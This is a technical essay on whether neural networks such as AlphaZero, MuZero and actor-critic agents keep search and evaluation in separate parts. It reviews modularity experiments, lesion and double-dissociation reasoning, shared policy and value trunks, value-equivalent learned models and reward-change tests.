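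This approach may have difficulty separating search from evaluation. Its preference for few active components helps to separate jobs that occur on different inputs, such as adding and multiplying. But a chess network that searches needs scores whenever it compares lines, so both jobs may be active in nearly every position. Merging them into one component would then reduce the number of active components, and only the preference for simple components would favour keeping them apart.

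### Does a divided structure divide the work?

If trained networks do not develop the right modules, a developer might build them in. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests whether a divided structure leads to a division of labour. Each recurrent network had two densely connected modules of 25 units, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. To solve the task, a module had to recognise its own digit, and the modules had to share about one bit of information, whether the other digit was odd or even.

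For two such modules, the score $Q$ applied to connections is $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$. It is 0 when the modules connect as densely to each other as within themselves, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects them. At $Q=0.4$, $p$ is about 0.11, which means about 69 of the 625 possible connections from one module to the other are present.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained probes to read each digit from each module, ablated one module at a time, and checked how much a module's activations varied with each digit. Even above $Q=0.4$, which researchers usually consider very modular, all three measures showed only weak specialisation, and they rose sharply only as $Q$ came close to its maximum. With dozens of connections available to carry a single bit, each module apparently received much more information about the other's digit than it needed.

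They then varied the task and the network to see what encourages specialisation.

- Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other.
- Modules with separate inputs specialised more than modules that received both digits. With shared input, modules specialised mainly when they were too small to recognise both digits alone.
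- Fewer connections between modules encouraged specialisation, and so did a narrow layer between the modules and the output.

A chess network trained in the usual way seems to meet few of these conditions. Every part works from the same board, and the best line of play and the position's score are closely related, since the score depends on what the players can do next. A large network also has spare units. This is only a reason to expect entanglement by default, because the experiment with digits is a toy problem and very large networks may behave differently. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changes over the steps of a recurrent network's computation, depending on when information arrives and how much can pass between modules, so such a network could have separate parts at one step and not at another.

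Other researchers change the training objective. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, published in late 2025, divides the units of a recurrent network into two groups in advance. It trains the network on its task while minimising the mutual information between the groups, or how much the activity of one reveals about the other. The groups specialised in function before their connections separated. On a task with two independent memory channels, networks trained without minimising mutual information mixed the channels within units, although the task didn't require it.

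This method works best where separation is easy to define, as with two independent memories. Search and evaluation are not independent, because a search has to use the scores. The activity of one part must therefore carry information about the other, and forcing their mutual information towards zero would stop them from working together. The 2025 paper leaves tasks that require stronger cooperation between modules to future work.

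Filan and colleagues tried to encourage structural modules directly. One method penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of $L$ during training, because a graph with low eigenvalues is easier to cut. On small digit images, this reduced the average n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Another method strengthened the links within random groups of units before training. In fully connected networks trained on digits and then pruned, this reduced the average n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. It had much less effect in convolutional networks.

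*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) is less favourable to structural methods, reporting that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles. Its own method makes groups of units compete for each input, so only a few groups process it. Accuracy stays close to that of ordinary training, and the groups specialise in particular classes of images.

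Competition of this kind separates inputs from one another rather than separating two jobs that apply to the same input. In a chess network, it might produce one group for closed positions and another for endgames, each with its own mixture of look-ahead and scoring. That could make the network easier to understand without making its evaluation easier to replace.

### What damage can prove

Ablation seems to offer a more direct test. If switching off one set of units ruins a network's look-ahead but leaves its scores intact, and switching off another set does the reverse, the network may have separate search and evaluation modules. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have used it for decades to draw the same kind of inference about people with brain damage.

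Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that readers have one module that stores whole words and another that applies pronunciation rules.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged this kind of inference with a neural network. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, he trained the network to map the spelling of words to their meanings. Feed-forward connections carried information from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back. He gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, so the network made better use of the recurrent connections for concrete words and depended less on the feed-forward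 ones.

Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, in different proportions, so the network did not have the separate modules for abstract and concrete words that the standard reasoning would suggest. Random damage to either set can also sometimes produce either kind of deficit, so the deficit from a single lesion does not reliably show where the damage is.

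The same could happen in a chess network. Ablating an early layer might mostly harm its predictions of later moves, while ablating a late layer might mostly harm its scores. We would expect this if the network searched early and evaluated late, but also if both outputs used every layer and depended on them to different degrees. Plaut's lesions did reveal a division between two sets of connections in his network, but it did not match the two categories of words.

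Bullinaria disputes how widely Plaut's result applies. He and Nick Chater studied fully distributed networks, in which every item uses the same units. They concluded that damage can produce a dissociation in one direction, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones, but not in both, provided the network is large enough that single units do not act as modules. He considers his disagreement with Plaut mostly a matter of terminology. But his simulations use networks with one hidden layer, while a deep chess network has many layers with different roles, much as Plaut's network had different pathways, so Plaut's warning seems more relevant there.

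Bullinaria also explains how a single pool of units can appear to contain two modules. Suppose a network's look-ahead is always right when at least half of its units remain and right 10% of the time otherwise, while the accuracy of its scores equals the share of units that remain.

| Units switched off | Look-ahead correct | Scores correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% |

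After light damage the network is better at look-ahead than at scoring, and after heavy damage it is better at scoring than at look-ahead. This is weak evidence for modules, despite its resemblance to a double dissociation, because the two lesions differ only in size and the lightly damaged network does better at both tasks. Stronger evidence would be two lesions where look-ahead is better after the first than after the second, and scoring is better after the second than after the first. Plaut's example shows that even this isn't conclusive.

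Chance can create the same appearance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve of performance. A researcher who ablates a thousand random sets of units in a chess network and reports the two most lopsided results will probably find a "search" set and an "evaluation" set. The researcher can guard against this by selecting the sets using some positions, testing them on others, and comparing them with random sets of the same size.

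Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover the structure of a cognitive system, and that researchers have to judge each case along with other evidence. Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction by making two separable variables look inseparable, as it does with the plan-and-value code. For a chess network, the other evidence would have to include what the affected parts compute, for instance whether inserting a different score there changes the choice between lines as it would if the network were searching.

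## Policy and value heads on a shared trunk

Most of the layers in AlphaZero's network are in a trunk shared by the policy and value heads. The heads have separate weights, but they are small, so treating the policy head as the search and the value head as the evaluation leaves out most of the layers.

### How two heads train one trunk

The trunk turns a position $s$ into a list of activations $h$, from which the heads compute the move probabilities $p$ and the score $v$. AlphaZero's training loss adds one error for each head (plus a penalty on large weights, which doesn't matter here). A weight in the policy head affects only the policy error, and a weight in the value head affects only the value error. A trunk weight $\theta_i$ affects both, so its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, is a sum:

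$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}(z-v)^2+\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\big(-\pi^{\top}\log p\big).$$

Suppose the trunk is a single unit with weight $w$, and its activation in some position is $h=w=1$. The value head outputs $v=0.5h=0.5$. The policy head gives move A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-h})\approx 0.73$ and move B the rest. The program won the game, so $z=1$. Training moves $w$ in the direction opposite to the total gradient.

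| Search visits to A | Gradient from value error | Gradient from policy error | Total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | +0.23 | −0.27 | $w$ rises, and A's probability moves away from 50% |
| 90% | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.67 | $w$ rises, and both outputs improve |

When the search splits its visits evenly, the combined update reduces the value head's error but increases the policy head's, a conflict researchers call gradient interference. When most visits go to A, training either head also reduces the other's error. The balance also depends on how the designer weights the two errors. If the value error counted for a quarter as much, the total gradient for an even split would be about +0.11, so $w$ would fall and the value error would grow.

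Noise in one head's targets can also affect the other head through the trunk. *DNA* (2022) illustrates this with a network that has two shared hidden layers and two heads, one learning $\sin(5x)$ and the other $\cos(5x)$ from noisy examples. The experiment fixes the noise in the cosine targets and varies the noise in the sine targets by a factor of a thousand. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is much noisier than the value gradient.

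### Shared and separate networks in Go

The original AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to score positions. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues combined them into one network with two heads and compared the two designs. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but its value error was lower and the program gained about 600 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

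Move prediction got slightly worse, so the gain probably came from elsewhere. Better position scores would help the tree search. A single network also needs less computation per position than two, so the search can run more simulations in the same time. The 600-point gain therefore reflects the whole program, including its external search, and much of it may have nothing to do with features that both heads use.

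Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called KLENT on 9×9 Go without tree search. Its value head predicts the value of every possible move, whereas AlphaZero's predicts only the value of the position. In tests against a fixed opponent, the program played the move its policy head rated highest. The researchers compared three designs at four points in training, measured in millions of calls to the game simulator.

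| Design | 200M | 400M | 600M | 800M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk, two heads | 53% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Two separate networks | 61% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Shared trunk, one head for both jobs | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The separate networks won more often early in training, but they needed about twice the computation, and the shared design caught up by the end. At equal computation, the shared trunk had the higher win rate, at 80% compared with 61% and later 89% compared with 85%. So sharing a trunk did not limit how well the policy head eventually played, although this result covers only one game and a small network of about two million weights.

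The single-head design used the same numbers as both move preferences and move values, and it hardly learned to play. Ota and colleagues conclude that a single output is too restrictive for both jobs. One trunk can support both outputs, but they evidently need different final steps.

### When sharing does harm

Across reinforcement learning, the evidence on sharing is mixed. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) describe two problems with a shared trunk in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. First, the policy and value objectives may interfere with each other, however the designer weights their errors. Second, a shared trunk practically forces both heads to train on the same data the same number of times, although value training tolerates many more repetitions than policy training.

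"Phasic Policy Gradient" trains separate policy and value networks. After every 32 rounds of policy training, it also trains the policy network to predict values through an extra head, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels automatically, the method learned from fewer samples than PPO in nearly every game. PPO is a standard algorithm, run here with a shared trunk.

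But Cobbe and colleagues ran PPO with two separate networks that never exchanged features, and they conclude from the results that sharing is critical in these games, perhaps because the input is an image. They also ran their own method on a single trunk, so that both heads read the same activations, and blocked the value gradient from reaching the trunk except in the occasional value phases. This worked almost as well as the two-network version, so the harm came mostly from how the value gradient reached the trunk during policy training.

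*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training collapsed when policy and value gradients both updated a shared transformer. When the transformer was frozen during value updates, the shared design performed about as well as separate networks. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system, also blocks the value gradient from the shared trunk, so its value head uses activations that were not trained on value errors.

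Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue against sharing for a different reason, that values depend on details a policy should ignore. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two levels start with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. A standard agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the starting position is worth 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one, although the best move is the same in both.

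The agent cannot see how long the level is, so a network can predict the resulting difference in value only by recognising the level, for example from its background colour. If the policy head reads the same features, it may learn to act on the background too, and then it will fail in new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus use two networks and train the policy network to predict advantages, or how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Advantages depend less on the length of a level than values do. On new levels, their best version scored 164 on a scale where PPO scores 100, compared with 152 for the method of Cobbe and colleagues. They write that their approach also beat every other method on the training levels, but their table shows Cobbe and colleagues' method ahead there, at 145 against 132. In a test on four games, a version whose policy network predicted values instead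 of advantages did worse on new levels. This supports their claim that both the interference and the content of the value target matter.

The choice of architecture is still open. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses fully separate networks because of Raileanu and Fergus's argument, while *ADAPT* shares a trunk to save computation.

### What separated networks learn

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) ask what information the policy (the "actor") and the value function (the "critic") each need. In their example, an agent on an assembly line inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a reward for every correct decision, and the episode ends if it accepts a defective part. Each level has its own number and selection of parts.

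Suppose a correct decision earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each part has an even chance of being defective. With three parts left, a perfect agent will earn three more points, so the value head needs only the number of parts left. The policy head needs only the current part's condition, defective or not. Neither piece of information helps the other head. An agent with only the count could do no better than rejecting every part, which earns an average of 1.5 points on a line of three.

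Garcin and colleagues measure such differences with mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if $X$ reveals nothing about $Y$, and one bit if $X$ settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let $Z$ be the activations at one step and $Z'$ those at the next.

- $I(Z;L)$ measures how well the activations identify the training level $L$. If some levels have three parts and others five, a count of five gives away the level, but a defective part does not.
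- $I(Z;V)$ measures how much they reveal about $V$, the reward still to come. The count determines it, and the state of the current part reveals nothing about it.
- $I((Z,Z');A)$ measures how well two consecutive sets of activations reveal the action $A$ between them. Knowing whether the part is defective gives one bit, because a perfect agent rejects exactly the defective parts. The count gives zero bits, since it falls by one either way.
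- $I(Z;Z')$ measures how well consecutive activations predict each other. On a line of three parts, a count of 3 leads to 2 and a count of 2 leads to 1, which makes one bit. The state of one part says nothing about the next part, so it gives zero bits.

They then trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and estimated the four quantities from 4,096 time steps. The table shows how these quantities changed for PPO when the policy and value function had separate networks instead of a shared trunk.

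| Measure | Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | the reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | the action taken | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | the next activations | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes match the assembly line. The policy network kept more information about actions and less about the level, while the value network did the opposite. Garcin and colleagues found the same pattern with two related algorithms. So separate policy and value networks draw on different information.

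The exception is that the policy network contained 37% more information about values, although it was never trained to reduce value errors. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The value network's estimates are part of the policy's training signal, so they influence which actions the agent learns and therefore which situations it sees. With separate networks, the agent's observations themselves contained more information about values. The policy network kept about the same share of that information, 90% compared with 89% for a shared trunk.

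The value network shaped what the policy network learned even though the two shared no weights, which matters for whether search and evaluation can be cleanly separated. The policy network also carried most of the available information about values on its own, but mutual information doesn't show that the policy used it.

Garcin and colleagues also report that separation improved performance and two separate networks beat a shared one with four times as many weights. This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that plain separation is harmful on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus describe that result as drastically worse training, with no sign of progress on many games. Garcin and colleagues cite both papers as evidence for full separation, but Cobbe and colleagues found a benefit only when the policy network also learned from values.

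A difference in training schedule may explain part of the conflict. In the experiments of Garcin and colleagues, the shared network made three passes over each batch of data for both policy and value. The separated policy network made one pass, and the separated value network made nine. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a single policy pass with extra value training works best. So some of the separated networks' advantage, and perhaps some of the changes in the table, may come from the schedule rather than the separate weights.

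### Can one trunk be optimal for both?

Besides reporting specialisation, Garcin and colleagues posit that a shared trunk generally cannot be optimal, or even nearly optimal, for both heads. They define a trunk as optimal for a head if it allows the head to reach the lowest possible error and it uses as few distinct internal states as possible.

On the assembly line, the best trunk for the policy has two states, "accept" and "reject". With at most three parts left, the best trunk for the value has three states. A shared trunk could store both the decision and the number of parts left, using six states such as "accept, two left". Both heads would then make no errors. This trunk fails only the condition that a trunk use as few states as possible, so the incompatibility comes from the definition and need not reduce performance.

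They give two reasons why the extra states could be costly in practice. A small trunk may not have room for both kinds of information. Information about the level may also lead the policy to overfit, and they derive a bound on this. The gap between the average reward on the training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the policy's activations, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is twice the largest possible value. In Ninja, $D$ is 20. If the activations identified each of 200 levels perfectly, the mutual information would be $\ln 200\approx 5.3$, and the bound would allow a gap of 4.6 points out of 10. If they carried no information about the level, there would be no gap.

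Those are good reasons to expect some harm from sharing when training data are limited. They are weaker for AlphaZero, which always starts from the same position and generates as many games as it needs. The six-state trunk also shows that heads with different requirements can share a trunk without an entangled code. It stores the action and the number of parts left as separate variables, and an experimenter could change either without changing the other.

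### Two tempting inferences

Policy and value heads have separate weights and produce different outputs, but this shows that the network computes moves and evaluations separately only if the heads do most of the computation. In the one-unit trunk above, both heads read the same activation, so changing it changes both outputs. An accurate value head shows only that the score can be read from the trunk. When a designer blocks the value head's gradient to the trunk, as in *ADAPT*, the head is simply a probe.

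The opposite argument is that moves and evaluations cannot be separated because a shared trunk improves play, which implies that both heads must use the same features. Sharing did improve play in AlphaGo Zero, but Ota and colleagues found a gain only at equal computation, and the Procgen results are mixed.

Even where sharing helps, common features are only one possible explanation. Sharing also reduces computation, which could account for part of the gain. Raileanu and Fergus suggest that value errors help the trunk learn to process images at all, because they provide a denser and less noisy training signal than policy errors.

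If both heads do use the same features, these might be facts about the board that any planner and any evaluation would need, such as which pieces attack which squares. Sharing such features would not necessarily prevent someone from replacing the evaluation, as the engine that counts available moves showed.

Gradient interference is better evidence, but it shows only that the trunk does not consist of separate parts, at least at that point in training. If each trunk weight served only one head, the other head's error would have zero gradient at that weight, and the two heads' gradients could not interfere. The policy and the value could still be separate variables, as they are in the plan-and-value code, where every unit serves both.

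Sharing between the policy and the value can even make it easier to change goals. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) describes a network in which the same few coefficients weight a set of basic policies and the matching components of the value function. Changing the coefficients changes the behaviour and its evaluation together, so the two remain consistent. The coefficients act somewhat like a goal slot, even though the policy and the value are far from separate.

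### The jobs that the heads do

The policy head only converts the trunk's final activations into probabilities for the next move, without generating or comparing possible courses of action. If the network looks ahead internally, most of the lookahead has to happen in the trunk, where it may influence both heads.

The policy head is arguably closer to an evaluation, since it scores actions. The theory behind KLENT makes this exact. Ota and colleagues prove that in games of limited length, their training rule leads to a policy that satisfies

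$$\pi(a|s)\propto\exp\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of the move and $\alpha$ is a constant, which they set to 0.03. If such a policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, then A is worth $0.03\ln 4\approx 0.04$ more than B. The policy head therefore contains its own ranking of the moves by value. A real network only approximates the theory, so this ranking can differ from the one its value head would give. The two heads of Leela's network, for example, can disagree about the best move.

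The value head's output does not feed into the policy head, so the policy does not necessarily use the value head's evaluation, although this is often assumed. Cobbe and colleagues add an extra value head to the policy network only to train the trunk. The policy may depend on some other score inside the trunk, on the same activations that the value head reads, or on no score at all.

KLENT uses its value head during training but not in tests. During training it picks moves with probabilities proportional to

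$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)+\beta\log\pi(a|s)}{\alpha+\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the policy head gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, and the value head scores A at 0 and B at 0.3. The program then plays B about 78% of the time in training. In a test it would play A, because it follows the policy head alone. Reversing the sign of the value head would change its play during training and would not change a single move in the tests.

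AlphaZero's external search uses both heads, so a new value head changes which moves the program plays, but the old policy head still steers the search toward the ones it used to choose. Suppose a developer reverses the sign of the value head to make the program try to lose. The policy head gives the good move, A, a probability of 0.8, and A's average score is now −0.2. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and a score of +0.1. If these scores stay constant, Braun's formula still sends about two thirds of the first 10 simulations to A, but only a third of the first 100 and about 13% of the first 800.

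With a short search, then, the program would still play the winning move, because the policy head learned from searches that used the old scores and still reflects the old goal. To replace that goal fully, the developer would have to train the policy head on the results of new searches. That training would also change the trunk that the value head uses, unless the developer blocked the policy head's gradient from reaching it.

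## MuZero: explicit search over a model trained on values

When AlphaZero's search code tries a move, it works out the next position from the rules of chess. The rules don't depend on the program's objective, so a developer who replaces the evaluation still has a correct transition model. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn its transition model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

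MuZero's search is ordinary code outside the network, so the architecture cleanly separates the search procedure from everything learned. But if the goal changes, the search still depends on a transition model trained for the old one.

### Three learned functions

- The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state $s^0$, which is a grid of numbers.
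- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's two heads do: $p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$.

To choose an action, the search code applies $h$ once and then runs simulations much as AlphaZero's does, but over a tree of hidden states. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At the end of each path, the code calls $g$ once to create a new hidden state and $f$ once to get that state's move probabilities and value. The score it carries back up the path is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards and the final value. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 0 and 1 followed by a value of 5 give $0+0.9\times 1+0.81\times 5=4.95$.

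MuZero's code checks the legality of moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which soon learns not to suggest illegal moves. The search can also continue past the end of a game.

For training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, applies $h$ to its first position, and applies $g$ five times with the actions that the player actually took. Training then reduces

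$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big(E_k^{\text{reward}}+E_k^{\text{value}}+E_k^{\text{policy}}\big)$$

plus the usual penalty on large weights. For the position $k$ actions later, the three errors compare the predicted reward with the real one, the value with the later result, and the move probabilities with the search's visit proportions. No term compares the hidden state with the next board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately leave the hidden states free to contain whatever helps these predictions. To correct a wrong value three steps ahead, training adjusts $g$ as well as $f$, so the evaluation's errors shape the transition model.

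### When two models are equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. It uses the Bellman update, which takes a function $v$ that scores states and a policy $\pi$, and looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s)=E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if the model and the environment give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

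Suppose a robot stands in a hall with three doors. The left door leads to a red room, the right to a blue room, and the middle to a garden. Collecting the prize in any of these places ends the task. The prize is worth 1 in each room and 0.5 in the garden, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. For a policy that takes the left door, updating the hall's value from these values gives $0.9\times 1=0.9$. The result is the same under a model in which the left door leads to the blue room, or to the red or blue room at random.

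If we add a function that scores the red room 0 and the blue room 3, the true update for turning left is 0. A model in which the left door leads to the blue room with probability $q$ gives $2.7q$, so only $q=0$ still qualifies. Each additional function or policy adds equations that a model must satisfy, so the class of equivalent models can never grow. More policies help because a policy that always turns left gives no information about the other doors.

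For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are known, the class has at most

$$|S|\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

dimensions after $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. With four states and three actions, three policies and four functions reduce this to zero, and only the true transitions remain. They don't recommend going that far, because a network with limited capacity does better to ignore details that planning never uses.

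*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them still produces an optimal policy. These models can ignore the background of an image, for example. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that minimising MuZero's value-learning loss does not always give the correct Bellman update when chance is involved.

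### Merging two rooms

The guarantee of optimal planning holds for the rewards the model was trained on. In the robot's case, the two rooms require the same predictions, so a network can represent both with a single hidden state. This merged model gives every policy its correct value, so more search will not reveal a problem.

Then the red room's prize falls to 0 and the blue room's rises to 3. If a developer retrains the reward and value predictions on equal numbers of visits to both rooms without changing the hidden states, the model will predict the average reward, 1.5, for the merged state.

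| First step | True value, old rewards | Merged model, old rewards | True value, new rewards | Merged model, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Right door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| Middle door | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The search can't choose between left and right, and changing the merged state's value would leave them tied. The model lacks a distinction that the new goal needs, whereas successor features fail after a reward change because their predictions follow an old policy. The developer would have to retrain $g$ so that the two doors lead to different hidden states. If both prizes had risen to 3, merging the rooms would have done no harm. The evaluation can therefore be replaced without retraining this model only if the new evaluation treats the two rooms alike.

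It is less clear how often a trained network merges states like this. MuZero also has to predict move probabilities, so two positions with equal values but different best moves need different hidden states. There is also evidence that values can contain a lot of information about transitions. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) start from an agent's values for known rewards and solve for the transitions. In a maze with one rewarded goal, squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values can't show which of them a move leads to. But they prove that a single reward function is enough in a finite environment without chance, if it avoids such coincidences. With chance, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

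In practice they recovered nearly perfect models of three versions of a small maze from agents trained on 1, 4 and 20 goals. Versions with more random moves needed more goals. They also trained agents to move a simulated arm to four positions. A policy trained entirely inside the recovered model was close to optimal at reaching particular angular velocities, even though the agents had only been trained to reach positions. This surprising result weakens any assumption that value training discards everything the goal doesn't need. But MuZero usually trains on one reward function, and a model recovered from an agent's values is not necessarily the one its search uses.

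### What the learned model gets right

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the transition model directly. They trained agents in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gave.

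The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew with the number of steps. Tests of every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, showed that the model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in their predictions for the agent's later, better policies. A search that uses such a model may therefore reach a good plan without rating it as good.

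To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with the learned model and with the true one. They replaced the value head's scores with random play inside the model, so that the scores couldn't compensate for a poor model. The policy head guided the search in one condition. In the other, which they call free search, all actions started with equal probability.

| Environment | Agents trained | Training steps | Free search with the learned model | Guided search with the learned model |
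|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | Partly works, far behind the true model | Better than the policy head alone |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1 million | Fails completely | Better than the policy head alone |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | Fails completely | No better than the policy head alone |

Even when guided search beat the policy head, it did so by much less than with the true model. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found smaller errors along the paths the search visited when the policy head guided it. Like AlphaZero's policy head, MuZero's saves time by pointing the search to promising moves, but it also keeps the search where the transition model is accurate.

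A developer who wants to change MuZero's goal can keep the old policy head or remove it. Keeping it steers the search towards what the old goal favoured, as in AlphaZero. Removing it lets the search spread into unreliable parts of the model, which in two of these three environments ruined performance even on the original goal. The search code will accept any rewards and values, but the model it searches works best for the behaviour that the old goal produced. So the search side is not neutral between goals, even though the architecture separates it cleanly from evaluation.

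This was a hard test for the model because errors could build up over many steps. Training had unrolled it for at most ten steps, while the random play ran for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go the full program, with both heads, performed as well with its learned model as with a perfect one in ten-second searches, about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and they suggest that the model is less accurate there. Jinke He and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to programs that add other training signals. They suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, and less through planning in the ordinary sense.

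### Changing the reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested MuZero after a change of reward, with a design borrowed from experiments on animals and people. The task has two possible endings at opposite sides of the environment.

1. The agent learns the task while one ending pays 4 and the other pays 2.
2. The first ending's reward drops to 1. The agent starts close to that ending, beyond a point of no return, so it experiences the new reward but nothing else.
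3. The agent starts from anywhere, and the experimenters measure how soon it heads for the ending that pays 2.

An agent that replans with a good model should switch to the better ending immediately. Regret is the sum of training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that miss that ending. In a small grid world, a method that learned a table of transitions and planned thoroughly had zero regret.

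The MuZero experiment used Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. At its best setting, MuZero had a regret of about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which learns values without a model. MuZero therefore adapted much faster than Sarsa but still fell well short of planning afresh. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference.

The likely cause is stale values, and merged states may have played no part. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that MuZero updates its values only for states it visits. After the reward drops, it visits only the area near the changed ending, so its values elsewhere still reflect the old reward of 4. The car needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach either ending from the test positions. Since each simulation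 adds one state to the tree, a search of 50 simulations can't look that far ahead and has to rely on the old values. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer MuZero-style program.

### Models trained to reconstruct observations

Other programs, most famously PlaNet and the Dreamer series, train their transition models to reconstruct what the agent sees. Such a model has to tell the red room from the blue room, so it can't represent them as the same state, even if their prizes are worth the same.

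Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested a DreamerV3-style model on images that contained four known task variables and a distracting pattern. When the additional training target was a single value, the model stored little about the variables. A linear probe could recover only a small share of their variation ($R^2$ = 0.10), compared with 0.765 when the target covered all four. Raising the number of independent predictions from one to four raised the number of stored variables to match, as one would expect from value equivalence. Reconstruction was enough to store the variables when they were visible in each frame. But the distracting pattern varied more than the variables did and took up much of what the model stored, so training on reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what a new goal will need.

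PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted poorly at first in the changed-reward test, which Wan and colleagues ran on images of a simulated arm with two targets. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, a 2023 follow-up, traced much of the problem to old experiences, which both programs store and keep training on. When the experimenters discarded the outdated experiences from the area where the reward had changed, both programs adapted, and DreamerV2's prediction for the changed target settled near the correct value of 1.

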